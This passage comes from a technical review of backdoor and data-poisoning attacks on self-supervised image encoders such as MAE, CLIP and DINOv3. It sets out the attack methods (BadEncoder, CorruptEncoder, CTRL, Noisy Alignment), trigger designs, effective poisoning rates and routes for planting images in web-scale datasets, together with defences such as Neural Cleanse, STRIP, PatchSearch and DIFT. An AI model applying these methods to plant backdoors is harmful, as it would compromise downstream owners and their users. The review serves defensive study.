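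The CIFAR100 column is the hardest to interpret because that dataset has no aeroplane class, so a Type III attack aimed at aeroplanes has no obvious target. The 20-class ImageNet subset does have an aeroplane class, and there nine triggers on MAE reached 61.00%, against a baseline of 8.10%.

The Type III results also depend heavily on the trigger. Shen and colleagues compared a white square with three coloured squares from earlier research, again on MAE.

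| Trigger | CIFAR10 | STL10 | ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 26.49 (34.75) | 7.19 (13.36) | 1.90 (6.30) |
| Coloured square 10 | 98.89 (57.04) | 97.74 (17.51) | 61.00 (8.10) |
| Coloured square 12 | 61.96 (53.78) | 98.05 (16.30) | 70.80 (6.60) |
| Coloured square 14 | 0.00 (57.61) | 62.74 (19.10) | 0.00 (8.00) |

The 98.89% is the best of four results on CIFAR10, and two of the other three are below their baselines. (The white square's clean-accuracy figures on CIFAR10 and STL10 match those of the single-trigger runs, so the team may have pasted it only once per picture.) The 0.00% for square 14 is especially odd because a trigger with no effect would have left the figure near 57%. The trigger evidently changed the feature vectors, but the CIFAR10 head assigned them to another class. A Type III attacker has no reference image to steer the vectors with.

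### How much each attacker changed

The main Type I run poisoned half of the downstream training set, or 25,000 of CIFAR10's 50,000 pictures. Anyone who glanced through the data would notice that, so the runs with less poisoning are more worrying. With 1% of CIFAR10 poisoned (500 pictures), the ASR was 94.67%. With 50 poisoned pictures and a trigger covering 0.05% of the image, it was still 89.37%. STL10 has a tenth as many training pictures, and poisoning 1% of them (50 pictures) gave an ASR of 56.23%.

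Fifty pictures can do this even when the encoder is clean and fixed, and even though a linear head for ten classes on these encoders has only 7,690 trainable parameters. A good general-purpose encoder captures many details of a picture, apparently including a small white square, and the head only has to learn that this detail predicts the target class. A downstream owner who downloads a clean encoder is therefore still exposed to Type I. Unlike with the other two attacks, though, the evidence is in data that the owner holds and can inspect.

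The main Type III run poisoned 4.5% of the pre-training set. Each of the 20 classes made up 5% of the set, so the attacker had altered 90% of the aeroplane pictures. The paper's appendix likewise equates a poisoning rate of 2.5% with half of the target class. Each trigger measured 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, so nine triggers covered about 45% of the image.

With 1.5% of the training images poisoned, or three in ten of the aeroplanes, the ASR on STL10 was still 95.76%. That rate is lower but still hardly realistic for someone posting images online, since 1.5% of DINOv3's training images would be about 25 million. The clean images of the target class may matter as much as the poisoned ones. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) found in tests of contrastive learning that a large number of clean images of the target class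 could stop the backdoor from forming.

Shen and colleagues concluded that the downstream phase is the easiest to attack and the pre-training phase the hardest. Their main results support that ranking only weakly, because the trigger, the amount of poisoning and the pre-training data all varied between attacks. Their tests of trigger size support it better. With a trigger of 10 by 10 pixels, Type I reached an ASR of 96.58% on STL10, but Type II reached only 36.71% on CIFAR10. Type III reached only 25.63% on STL10, even with nine triggers of 30 by 30 pixels.

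### Why masking interferes

Shen and colleagues suggest that one trigger works poorly against MAE because masking can hide it during pre-training. MAE hides 147 of the 196 patches in each picture. A trigger of 50 by 50 pixels touches at least 16 patches, and the chance that all 16 are hidden is below 1%. The encoder therefore nearly always receives part of the trigger, but on average it receives only about a quarter of the trigger's patches, and which ones it receives changes each time.

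Repeating the trigger gives the encoder more fragments to learn from. With three copies, the ASR on CIFAR10 was already 95.97%. Moving a single trigger to the centre of the picture or onto the object made little difference, and the ASR on STL10 stayed between 26% and 29%.

Results from contrastive learning fit this explanation. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers with MoCo-v3, a contrastive method that hides no patches. Using five triggers instead of one raised the ASR only from about 35% to 40%. Repeating the trigger seems to help the attack much more when the encoder receives only part of each image.

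CAE hid only half of each picture, so it should have been easier to attack than MAE if masking were the main obstacle, but it was much harder. The two encoders also differ in what they predict, and the team gave CAE half as many passes over the training pictures, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of masking.

Saha and colleagues had also found MAE hard to attack with one trigger. They proposed two other explanations, that MAE does not train on pairs of altered pictures or that their full fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor. Shen and colleagues later kept the encoder fixed and the single trigger still had little effect, so fine-tuning cannot explain their result.

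Masking interferes with Type II for a different reason. This attack compares the altered encoder's output with the clean encoder's, and random masking makes the two outputs represent different patches. With masking on, the attack success rate on STL10 was 0.00% and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 47.00%, compared with 99.18% and 94.61% with masking off. Masking doesn't protect users, because it is part of the training procedure rather than the weights, and an attacker who has the weights can turn it off.

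### Three ways to look for a backdoor

Shen and colleagues chose one defence that examines the finished classifier, one that examines each incoming picture and one that examines the training set. All three came from research on ordinary supervised classifiers.

Neural Cleanse examines the classifier. It relies on the fact that a backdoor is a shortcut: a small patch is enough to send any picture to the target class, while reaching a normal class usually takes larger changes. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, therefore take each class *y* in turn and search for the smallest patch that sends clean pictures to it:

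$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y,\ f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

Here Δ holds the patch's colours, and the mask *m* sets how far each pixel changes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss ℓ is small when the classifier *f* predicts *y*, and the term with λ penalises large patches.

The method then looks for a class whose patch is unusually small. It divides the distance between that patch's size and the median size by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. The result is called the anomaly index, and values above 2 are considered suspicious. If the median size is 100 pixels and the median absolute deviation is 12, a patch of 40 pixels has an index of 60 / 17.8, or about 3.4. In the original tests on digits, road signs and faces, all six backdoored models scored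 above 3 and all the clean ones below 2.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each incoming picture by blending it with several others and seeing how much the classifier's predictions vary. Blending a clean handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gave varied predictions. When the 8 carried a trigger whose target class was 7, the classifier labelled every blend as 7. STRIP measures the variation with entropy, which is zero when the classifier gives every blend the same class with complete certainty, and flags pictures whose entropy is too low. In the original tests, with the threshold set to flag 1% of clean pictures, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

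Spectral signatures are traces that poisoned pictures leave in the feature vectors of a training set. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take all the pictures with one label, compute their mean feature vector $\bar h$ and find the direction *v* in which the vectors vary most. Each picture then gets an outlier score:

$$\tau_i=\big((h(x_i)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

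The defender removes the pictures with the highest scores and retrains the network. Tran and colleagues proved that this direction separates clean from poisoned pictures if the two groups' means are far enough apart:

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where σ² limits the variance of each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below half. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the means must be at least 7.7σ apart. At 1%, they must be 24.5σ apart, so small amounts of poisoning are harder to find. On CIFAR10, removing the outliers usually brought the ASR back to within a point of a clean network's. The method did not work on raw pixels, only on features from a network that had learned from the poisoned data. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the same idea to flag suspicious training pictures.

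### Which attacks the defences caught

The table lists Shen and colleagues' results for CIFAR10 first and STL10 second, except that the spectral score for Type III comes from the 20-class ImageNet subset used in pre-training.

| Defence and measure | Type I | Type II | Type III, nine triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse: anomaly index | 2.27, 2.15 | 0.82, 1.48 | 1.57, 1.97 |
| STRIP: triggered pictures missed | 0.75%, 7.50% | 99.50%, 99.38% | 11.00%, 94.06% |
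| STRIP: clean pictures flagged | 2.25%, 2.19% | 3.00%, 0.94% | 4.25%, 1.56% |
| Spectral signatures: poisoned score against clean score | 7.83 against 5.67, 10.87 against 7.79 | Not applicable | 7.51 against 4.31 |

Spectral signatures gave poisoned pictures higher scores than clean ones in both Type I runs, but half the data in those runs was poisoned. If the poisoned pictures came evenly from all ten classes, about ten in eleven pictures labelled as the target class were poisoned, far outside the range the theorem covers. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the order reversed, with scores of 5.55 for poisoned pictures and 7.82 for clean ones on CIFAR10. Under the same assumption, about 9% of the target class was then poisoned, a share at which Tran and colleagues had clearly separated the two groups. A likely reason is that their network had learned to treat the trigger as a sign of the class,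 whereas a fixed, clean encoder had not.

The method has a more basic problem for Type III because it sorts pictures by label before scoring them, and a real pre-training set has no labels. The ImageNet subset had labels only because researchers had added them for other purposes.

Neural Cleanse narrowly detected Type I, with an index of 2.15 against a threshold of 2, and narrowly missed Type III on STL10, with an index of 1.97. A slightly different run could have changed either verdict. The comparison includes no indices for clean classifiers, so it doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. The Type II indices are well below 2, and Jia and colleagues also found values below 2 for classifiers built on their altered encoders. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also concluded that existing defences do not adapt easily to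 classifiers built on poisoned contrastive encoders.

No defence detected the Type II attack, but only two of them could have. Spectral signatures are used to find poisoned training images, so they could not detect an attacker who changes the weights without adding such images to the model owner's or downstream owner's datasets.

STRIP failed almost completely on Type II. Shen and colleagues suggest that the altered encoder moves triggered pictures towards the reference image, so that STRIP wrongly classes them as clean pictures of a truck. This cannot be the full explanation, because if the classifier still labelled every blend a truck, the entropy would be low and STRIP would flag the picture. A more plausible reason is that blending fades the trigger until the encoder stops responding to it, and the predictions then vary as they would for any clean picture.

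## Experiments with poisoned pre-training images

The malicious donor in Shen and colleagues' experiment planted a backdoor without changing any labels. Other teams have studied how an encoder learns to link a trigger with a class, how many poisoned images this takes, and how a model owner might find them.

### How an encoder links a trigger to a class

A contrastive encoder learns to give two altered versions of the same picture similar feature vectors. If an attacker pastes the same patch on many pictures of Rottweilers and on nothing else, the encoder can match the two versions of a poisoned picture by either the dog or the patch. Saha and colleagues suggest that the patch is easier to learn because it varies much less than the dogs do. The encoder then associates the patch with Rottweilers, so a picture of a bridge with the patch on it gets a feature vector close to those of the dogs.

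In 2023, Li, Pang and colleagues, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, expressed the idea algebraically. They assume that the feature vector of a poisoned picture is roughly a mixture of the clean picture's vector *h*(*x*) and the trigger's vector *h*(*t*), with a weight α between 0 and 1:

$$h(x\oplus t) = (1-\alpha)\,h(x)+\alpha\,h(t)$$

Write $x^+$ and $t^+$ for the picture and trigger as they appear in the other altered version. Training increases the dot product of the two versions' vectors, which is

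$$(1-\alpha)^2\,h(x)\cdot h(x^+)+\alpha^2\,h(t)\cdot h(t^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[h(x)\cdot h(t^+)+h(t)\cdot h(x^+)\big]$$

The term in square brackets grows as the dog's vector and the trigger's vector get closer, so ordinary training pulls them together. Its weight, α(1 − α), is 0.25 when α is 0.5 but about 0.05 when α is 0.05 or 0.95. A trigger that is too faint or too strong should therefore work less well.

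Li and colleagues tested this by strengthening the trigger and checking which training images lay closest to images containing it. The share of these neighbours that belonged to the target class rose from 0 to 100%, then fell back to 0. The attack success rate (ASR) rose and fell in the same way, but at slightly higher trigger strengths. In a supervised classifier, the ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there, because the false label links the trigger to the target class however strong the trigger is.

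Saha and colleagues ran a control experiment on ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 pictures from 100 of ImageNet's classes. When the trigger could appear in both altered versions of a poisoned picture, the attack success rate (ASR) was 9.3%. When they put the trigger in only one version, the ASR was 1.1%, not far above the 0.5% of a clean model. They concluded that the attack probably does not depend on matching a version that has the trigger with one that lacks it.

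*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a later attack that depends on this. The attack, CorruptEncoder, combines an object of the target class, a trigger and an unrelated background in one picture. Random cropping then often produces one version with only the object and another with only the trigger. The two findings are compatible if the encoder relies on the trigger only when it has no other feature to match the versions by. In Saha and colleagues' control, both versions came from the same picture of a dog, so the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the trigger. In a CorruptEncoder picture, the trigger is often the only distinctive thing in one of the versions.

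### When a caption does the work of a label

Attackers can poison image-text training more directly. CLIP is trained to raise the similarity between a picture and its caption, so a caption that names the target class works much like a false label. The picture can show anything, as long as it contains the trigger.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested poisoning on a set of 3 million captioned pictures. With 300 poisoned pairs (0.01% of the set), the model put about half of the test pictures containing the trigger in the target class, out of 1,000 possible classes. Pairs of pictures with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. Attempts to change the model's label for one particular picture, without a trigger, succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned pairs.

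The attacker still faces a difficulty that a false label does not pose. The attack needs the image encoder to change, but training can bring a picture and its caption together by changing the image encoder, the text encoder or both. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, because it is easier for training to move the trigger's vector than the vectors of all those sentences.

Those results are for zero-shot classification, in which the user writes a sentence for each class. The backdoor sometimes failed against a linear head on the same encoder, and Carlini and Terzis did not explain why. One possible reason is that training moves the vectors of triggered pictures towards those of the captions. A zero-shot classifier compares pictures with the caption vectors directly, whereas a linear head learns from real pictures of the class, whose vectors may lie elsewhere. If so, the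 50% figure overstates the risk to downstream owners who attach their own head.

### From 9% to 97% with the same number of pictures

The table compares the main attacks. Where it gives a range, the ASR varied with the training method or the downstream task. The chance figures assume that a clean model spreads its predictions evenly over the classes.

| Attack | Training set | Poisoned pictures | Share of the target class | ASR (%) | Baseline ASR (%) |
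|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False captions, 2021 | 3 million image-text pairs | 300 (0.01%) | None needed: pictures can show anything | About 50 | 0.1 by chance |
| Pasted patch, 2021 | ImageNet-100 | About 650 (0.5%) | Half | 9.3–29.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| CTRL, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | A tenth | 61.9–85.3 | 10 by chance |
| CTRL, 2023 | ImageNet-100 | About 1,270 (1%) | Nearly all | 20.4–39.2 | 1 by chance |
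| CorruptEncoder, 2022 | 100 ImageNet classes | 650 (0.5%) | Equal in number to half a class, made from 3 pictures | 72.1–96.2 | 0–1.5 |
| Noisy Alignment, 2025 | ImageNet-100 | About 650 (0.5%) | Equal in number to half a class | 64.8–97.1 | About 0.5, from the 2021 tests of the same triggers |

The pasted-patch attack is from Saha and colleagues. They counted how many of 4,950 test pictures from the other 99 classes were wrongly assigned to the target class, and the table gives these counts as percentages. Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the target class. With BYOL, a method that trains on pairs of altered pictures without negative pairs, the ASR was 74% when the target was "gas mask" and 6% when it was "vacuum cleaner". Poisoning 0.05% of the set, about 65 pictures, had almost no effect.

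CTRL, the attack by Li and colleagues, spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture, so the pattern survives cropping and is hard to see. The paper's headline ASR of 99% comes from a test in which the pattern was five times as strong in the test pictures as in the training pictures. The table uses the paper's main results, in which it was twice as strong.

Li and colleagues state that the earlier patch attack succeeded at most 2% of the time on ImageNet-100, but in their own rerun it succeeded 5.5% to 10.2% of the time. The 2% may come from Saha and colleagues' test on the full ImageNet, where a clean head assigned 1,013 triggered pictures to the target class. If they used ImageNet's standard test set, that is 2.0% of 49,950 pictures.

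CorruptEncoder is most worrying because it needs so little material. The attacker starts with three pictures of the target class, while earlier attacks needed hundreds. The pre-training set also need not contain the downstream task's classes. An encoder trained on 100 ImageNet classes plus 650 composites gave an attack success rate of 89.9% on a task with 100 other classes. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 61.2%, compared with 60.8% for a clean encoder.

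Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, offer an explanation of why the earlier attacks were weak. Those attacks tie the trigger to the target class but do nothing about the rest of the picture, so a panda with a trigger still looks like a panda to the encoder. Let *u* be the feature vector of a reference picture, scaled to length 1, and *v* the vector of the triggered panda. Split *v* into a part of length *a* along *u* and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity is then

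$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

If *a* is 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder raises the similarity to 0.83 while *a* stays the same. The Noisy Alignment attack therefore trains the encoder to ignore the panda. Each poisoned picture combines a reference picture with an unrelated picture that carries the trigger. The encoder can match crops from the two halves only by ignoring what the unrelated picture shows.

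This explanation is plausible, but the comparison with CorruptEncoder does not isolate it, because Chen and colleagues used about 650 reference pictures, as many as the poisoned pictures, but ran CorruptEncoder with its original small set.

A bigger problem is that results vary widely when rival teams rerun the same attack. Four teams have tested the 2021 patch attack on 100 ImageNet classes with about 650 poisoned images, the same small network (ResNet-18) and the same training method (MoCo v2). Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 5.5%, Saha and colleagues 9.3%, Tejankar and colleagues 14.2% and Chen and colleagues 50.9%. Encoder quality does not explain the spread, because the lowest and highest figures both come from encoders with clean accuracy just under 70%. CorruptEncoder's success rate fell from 96.2% in its inventors' test to 55.1% in Chen and colleagues' rerun,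 even though the rerun used an improved version.

The disagreement over CTRL is easier to explain. Li and colleagues did not blur images during training. Blurring is a common step in contrastive learning, and it damages CTRL's faint pattern. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, CTRL reached 22.0% with blurring and 81.1% without it, close to the 85.3% Li and colleagues reported. An attacker who posts images online cannot choose the model owner's training steps, so the lower figure is more realistic when the owner uses blurring.

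The stated poisoning rates also contain mistakes. Li and colleagues describe 0.5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as 100 images, but it is 250. Chen and colleagues give 2,500 images as 0.5% of the same set, but that is 5% of the set, or half of the target class.

These experiments establish that a few hundred poisoned images can plant a backdoor in an encoder trained on about a hundred thousand images. But they are a poor basis for ranking the attacks, because each new attack did best in tests that its own inventors ran.

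### Getting pictures into the training set

All these teams put the poisoned pictures into the training set themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outsider could do so. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, many publishers of large datasets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pictures, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the websites later shut down, and their domain names go back on sale. Anyone who buys one can choose what future users of the dataset download from it.

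In 2022 the team counted how many images in ten popular datasets were hosted on domains that anyone could buy. With $1,000, an outsider could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset. With $60, an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of either of two captioned image datasets, LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is roughly 40,000 images in LAION-400M or 70,000 in COYO-700M, far more than the 300 that Carlini and Terzis needed.

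However, the outsider controls only the pictures, because the published list fixes the captions. The false-caption attack would therefore work only by replacing pictures whose captions already name the target class. A team that downloaded its copy before the website changed hands would be safe.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind. They told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six adopted the recommended integrity check, which relies on a published checksum for each picture. They also added support for these checks to the most popular download tool. However, the checks also reject pictures that a host has merely resized or recompressed, and they cannot detect poisoning that was already present when the maintainer first collected a picture.

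An attacker could target DINOv3 by posting pictures on Instagram, which anyone with an account can do, but could not use expired websites. Meta kept only about one image in ten, so an attacker would have to post about ten pictures, on average, for each one that entered the training set. Unusual pictures might have better odds. Meta sampled its clusters evenly, so a picture in a small cluster was more likely to be selected than one in a large cluster, and pictures that share a trigger might form a small cluster of their own. This would have to be tested with DINOv2's features, which Meta used for the clustering.

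### A hundred thousand pictures and 1.7 billion

ImageNet-100 is about 13,000 times smaller than DINOv3's selected set of 1,689 million images. Poisoning 0.5% of DINOv3's set would take 8.4 million images, more than almost any outsider could plant. The experiments reached that rate with 650 images, which would be only 0.00004% of DINOv3's set. The threat therefore depends largely on whether an attack needs a certain number of poisoned images or a certain share of the training set.

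Carlini and Terzis found evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the training set. With 300 poisoned pairs, their attack worked equally well whether the training set had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it worked equally well up to a million pairs and then weakened, so the share also matters once it is small enough. Larger models were easier to attack. The attack never planted the backdoor in a model with a million parameters but always did in one with 30 million, far fewer than the 6.7 billion in DINOv3's largest model.

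Saha and colleagues' results without captions suggest the opposite. When they poisoned every picture of the target class in ImageNet-100, about 1,300 pictures, the ASR was 34.0%. Poisoning one whole class of the full ImageNet, again about 1,300 pictures, gave only the 2.0% mentioned above, against 0.1% for a clean model. The full training set was ten times larger, but it also had ten times as many classes, and the model classified many triggered pictures as other breeds of dog instead of the chosen one. The comparison therefore exaggerates the effect of size alone.

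Real web collections also differ from most of these experiments, in which the attacker poisoned a large part of the target class. Instagram has an enormous number of clean pictures of dogs, which could stop a backdoor from forming, as in the watermarking tests described earlier. A rare class, such as a new product or a little-known person, would be an easier target because it has fewer clean pictures.

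DINOv3's training method offers no obvious protection against poisoned images. It also matches different crops of the same image. BYOL, the most similar method in Saha and colleagues' study, had the highest average attack success rate.

Recent experiments are not much closer to this scale. Chen and colleagues' main tests in 2025 used ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) attacked models that sort pictures into groups without labels, and their largest effects also came from small research datasets (ImageNet-10, ImageNet-Dogs and STL-10). Anyone estimating the risk to a model like DINOv3 therefore has to extrapolate from training sets hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

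### Cleaning the training set

A model owner can weaken these attacks by changing how training alters the pictures. Zhang and colleagues took both crops from neighbouring parts of the picture, so that one crop would rarely show only the object while the other showed only the trigger. This cut CorruptEncoder's ASR from 89.9% to 0.9%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 61.2% to 56.3%. Tejankar and colleagues used i-CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture onto another to discourage the encoder from relying on any small region. Against the patch attack on a vision transformer, it cut the ASR from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%.

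Neither change shows whether anyone tampered with the data. PatchSearch, Tejankar and colleagues' main method, looks for the poisoned pictures and needs no labels or trusted images. The owner trains an encoder on the suspect data and groups the training pictures into 1,000 clusters by their feature vectors. For a given picture, the software finds the small region that most affects which cluster the picture belongs to. It then pastes that region onto 1,000 other pictures and counts how many move to the first picture's cluster. A high count suggests that the region contains a trigger, since an ordinary feature such as a dog's ear should move few pictures.

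PatchSearch saves time by testing a few pictures per cluster and repeatedly dropping the least suspicious clusters, so it scores only about 6% of the training set. It uses the 20 most suspicious patches to train a small classifier that recognises the trigger, and removes every picture the classifier flags. The owner then trains a new encoder on the remaining pictures.

PatchSearch found 98.8% of about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, but more than half of the 1,567 images it removed were clean. The attack success rate fell from 34.5% to 0.8%, close to the clean model's 0.5%. When the data contained no poison, PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images, or 5% of the set, and accuracy dropped only slightly. Removing the same share of DINOv3's training images would discard about 84 million.

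PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the pictures. CTRL's pattern covers the whole picture, so there is no patch to cut out. PatchSearch also needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor well. On ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2, the attack was too weak for the method to find the poisoned pictures, so the team had to search with a vision transformer. An owner who screens data with a small encoder could therefore miss poison that affects a larger one.

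Density-based filtering does not need a patch. It relies on the tendency of poisoned pictures to get nearly identical feature vectors, which form an unusually dense group. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT*, apply it while training is still under way. For each picture they measure the distance $d_k$ from its feature vector to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, and define the local density as

$$\rho = \frac{1}{d_k}$$

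Density is the inverse of the distance to a picture's *k*-th neighbour, so distances of 0.1 and 0.5 give densities of 10 and 2. Some unpoisoned pictures also lie in dense groups, so DIFT compares the densest pictures with ten clean examples from each class. An ordinary picture should be near the examples of some class, so DIFT flags only those that are far from all of them. It repeats the check as training continues, selects the pictures flagged every time, and adds others that resemble them. Finally, it briefly trains the encoder to push the selected pictures' vectors apart, then continues normal training without those pictures.

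Against CTRL on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, DIFT reduced the ASR from 99.0% to 2.0%, and accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 87.0%. An older density filter, followed by retraining, left an ASR of 47.4%. Without the step that pushes the suspected images apart, DIFT still left an ASR of 86.4%. On ImageNet-100, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, ASRs ranged from 49% to 67% before DIFT and from 3.6% to 5.3% after it, and accuracy fell by about four points.

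The ten clean examples per class are easy to obtain for CIFAR-10, but a collection of Instagram pictures has no list of classes to choose them from. Web collections also contain many copies and near-copies of popular pictures, which would form dense groups even without an attack. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training set in every test, and their mathematical argument for why poisoned pictures cluster gives a weaker guarantee as that rate falls. A few hundred poisoned pictures among 1.7 billion would be much harder for the filter to find.

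## Experiments with encoders altered before release

An attacker who controls an encoder's weights can adjust them until the backdoor works and test the result before publishing it. The attack does not depend on a few hundred poisoned pictures surviving someone else's selection and training.

### Dishonest owners and republishers

Jia and colleagues consider two attackers. One is a dishonest model owner who trains an encoder, adds a backdoor and releases it. The other is a third party who downloads someone else's clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. Both start from a clean encoder, so the same method works for both. This threat model remains standard. *DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on defences, also assumes an attacker who controls pre-training and releases the backdoored model on a public platform.

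An owner who alters an encoder before release has the pre-training images and users who already trust the name. Someone who republishes an altered copy of another owner's encoder may lack those images and has to get people to download that copy instead of the original. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, suggest that attackers could do this by hijacking web addresses. The original also stays in circulation, so anyone with both versions can compare them. If the owner made the alteration, there may be no clean version to compare with.

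The experiments assume that someone has already downloaded the altered encoder. They measure how it affects the systems built on it, but not how often people download such encoders. Jia and colleagues state that their attack matters only to customers who take an encoder from an untrusted source.

### BadEncoder's two aims

BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues, has to make triggered pictures resemble a reference image of the target class, and it has to leave ordinary pictures alone. Write *h* for the clean encoder, *h′* for the altered one, *r* for the reference image and *x* ⊕ *t* for a picture *x* with the trigger added. The attack tries to make three cosine similarities as high as possible:

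$$\mathrm{sim}\big(h'(x\oplus t),\,h'(r)\big),\qquad \mathrm{sim}\big(h'(r),\,h(r)\big),\qquad \mathrm{sim}\big(h'(x),\,h(x)\big)$$

Raising the similarity between *h′*(*x* ⊕ *t*) and *h′*(*r*) moves the features of triggered pictures towards those of the reference image. Keeping *h′*(*r*) close to *h*(*r*) makes it likely that a head will still recognise the reference image, which the inheritance bound requires. Keeping *h′*(*x*) close to *h*(*x*) preserves accuracy on ordinary pictures, so that users do not notice the alteration.

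Jia and colleagues removed each part of the attack in turn, using an encoder trained on CIFAR10 and a classifier for STL10. The full attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.73%. Without the part that moves triggered pictures, the ASR was 9.48%, about the same as for a clean encoder. Without the part that holds the reference image in place, it was 59.15%. Removing the part that protects ordinary pictures cut clean accuracy from about 76% to 50%. The ASR also fell, to 9.09%, because the damaged classifier no longer recognised the reference image.

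The attacker must choose a task, such as reading traffic signs, and a target class within it, then find at least one picture of that class online. They also need a collection of unlabelled pictures, called a shadow dataset, but not the downstream owner's data or any control over how the owner trains the head. An older method, the latent backdoor attack, needs labelled pictures from the downstream task. Even with half of the test pictures from the other classes, it reached an attack success rate of only 13% to 24% in Jia and colleagues' comparison.

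### Results on home-made and released encoders

Jia and colleagues first trained their own encoders with SimCLR on CIFAR10 or STL10. They then attacked two released encoders, one that Google had trained on ImageNet and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. The downstream tasks were classifying traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 classes), house numbers (SVHN, ten digits) and everyday objects. Each cell gives the ASR in per cent, with a clean encoder's baseline ASR in brackets. The last column uses CIFAR10 for the encoder trained on STL10, and STL10 for the others.

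| Encoder | Traffic signs | House numbers | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR10 | 98.64 (2.79) | 99.14 (37.53) | 99.73 (10.38) |
| Trained on STL10 | 95.04 (1.67) | 97.64 (46.11) | 98.51 (12.30) |
| Google's, trained on ImageNet | 98.93 (5.47) | 99.93 (32.28) | 99.99 (10.24) |
| CLIP, with a trained head | 99.33 (5.37) | 99.99 (20.79) | 99.81 (10.00) |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 99.82 (1.96) | 100.00 (53.55) | 99.96 (10.08) |

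The traffic-sign column is the most convincing because its baselines are low. For house numbers, the target class in the first four rows was the digit one, the most common class in that dataset, so even clean classifiers often chose it. The zero-shot test used the digit zero, but its result means little because its classifier labelled only 11.73% of ordinary pictures correctly before the attack.

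Clean accuracy usually changed by less than one point. With the encoder trained on CIFAR10, for example, accuracy on traffic signs rose from 81.84% to 82.27%. The exception was house numbers, where accuracy rose by about ten points with both encoders that the researchers had pre-trained themselves. Jia and colleagues suspect that the additional training improved the features for this noisy dataset. If so, their comparison mixes the effects of the backdoor and the extra training, and a clean encoder with the same amount of additional training would have been a better control.

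A republisher who lacks the pre-training images can still carry out the attack, with a somewhat lower success rate. When Jia and colleagues used 10,000 food photographs as the shadow dataset for the CIFAR10 encoder, the attack success rate (ASR) was 93.27% on traffic signs, 84.80% on house numbers and 98.15% on objects. With 10,000 of the original pre-training images, it was above 98% on all three. They had no access to CLIP's pre-training data, so they used the CIFAR10 training images instead.

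One altered encoder can also carry several backdoors. With three triggers for three classes of STL10, the attack success rate was above 99% for each trigger. With three triggers for three different tasks, the rates were 93.35%, 100% and 100%.

### The choice of reference image

The high success rates depend on the finished classifier recognising the reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks from the internet. The attack success rate was 99.73% with the first, but only 11.64% and 0.23% with the other two, because the classifier did not recognise them as trucks. The main results use the first photograph.

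An attacker who cannot see the downstream classifier would not know which photograph to use, but they can use several at once. Using all three truck photographs together gave an attack success rate of 99.24%. A single recognisable photograph was enough. The task itself is harder to guess, and an encoder altered to cause stop-sign predictions has little effect on a blood-cell classifier, which has no stop-sign class.

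The trigger was also easy to see. On the home-made encoders it was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in a 32 by 32 picture, about 10% of the area. On the released encoders it covered about 5%.

Jia and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in every test, so their results do not cover full fine-tuning. The heads were small networks with two hidden layers, so the results do not depend on the head being linear. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* classifies BadEncoder as an attack that fine-tuning weakens. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) is about backdoors that fine-tuning activates.

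### Triggers that are harder to see

Researchers had already designed faint triggers for supervised classifiers, such as a slight warping of the picture or a photo filter. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several of these triggers in BadEncoder in place of its white square. The warping trigger had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 10.93% across six combinations of pre-training and downstream data, and two photo filters averaged 25.90% and 21.46%.

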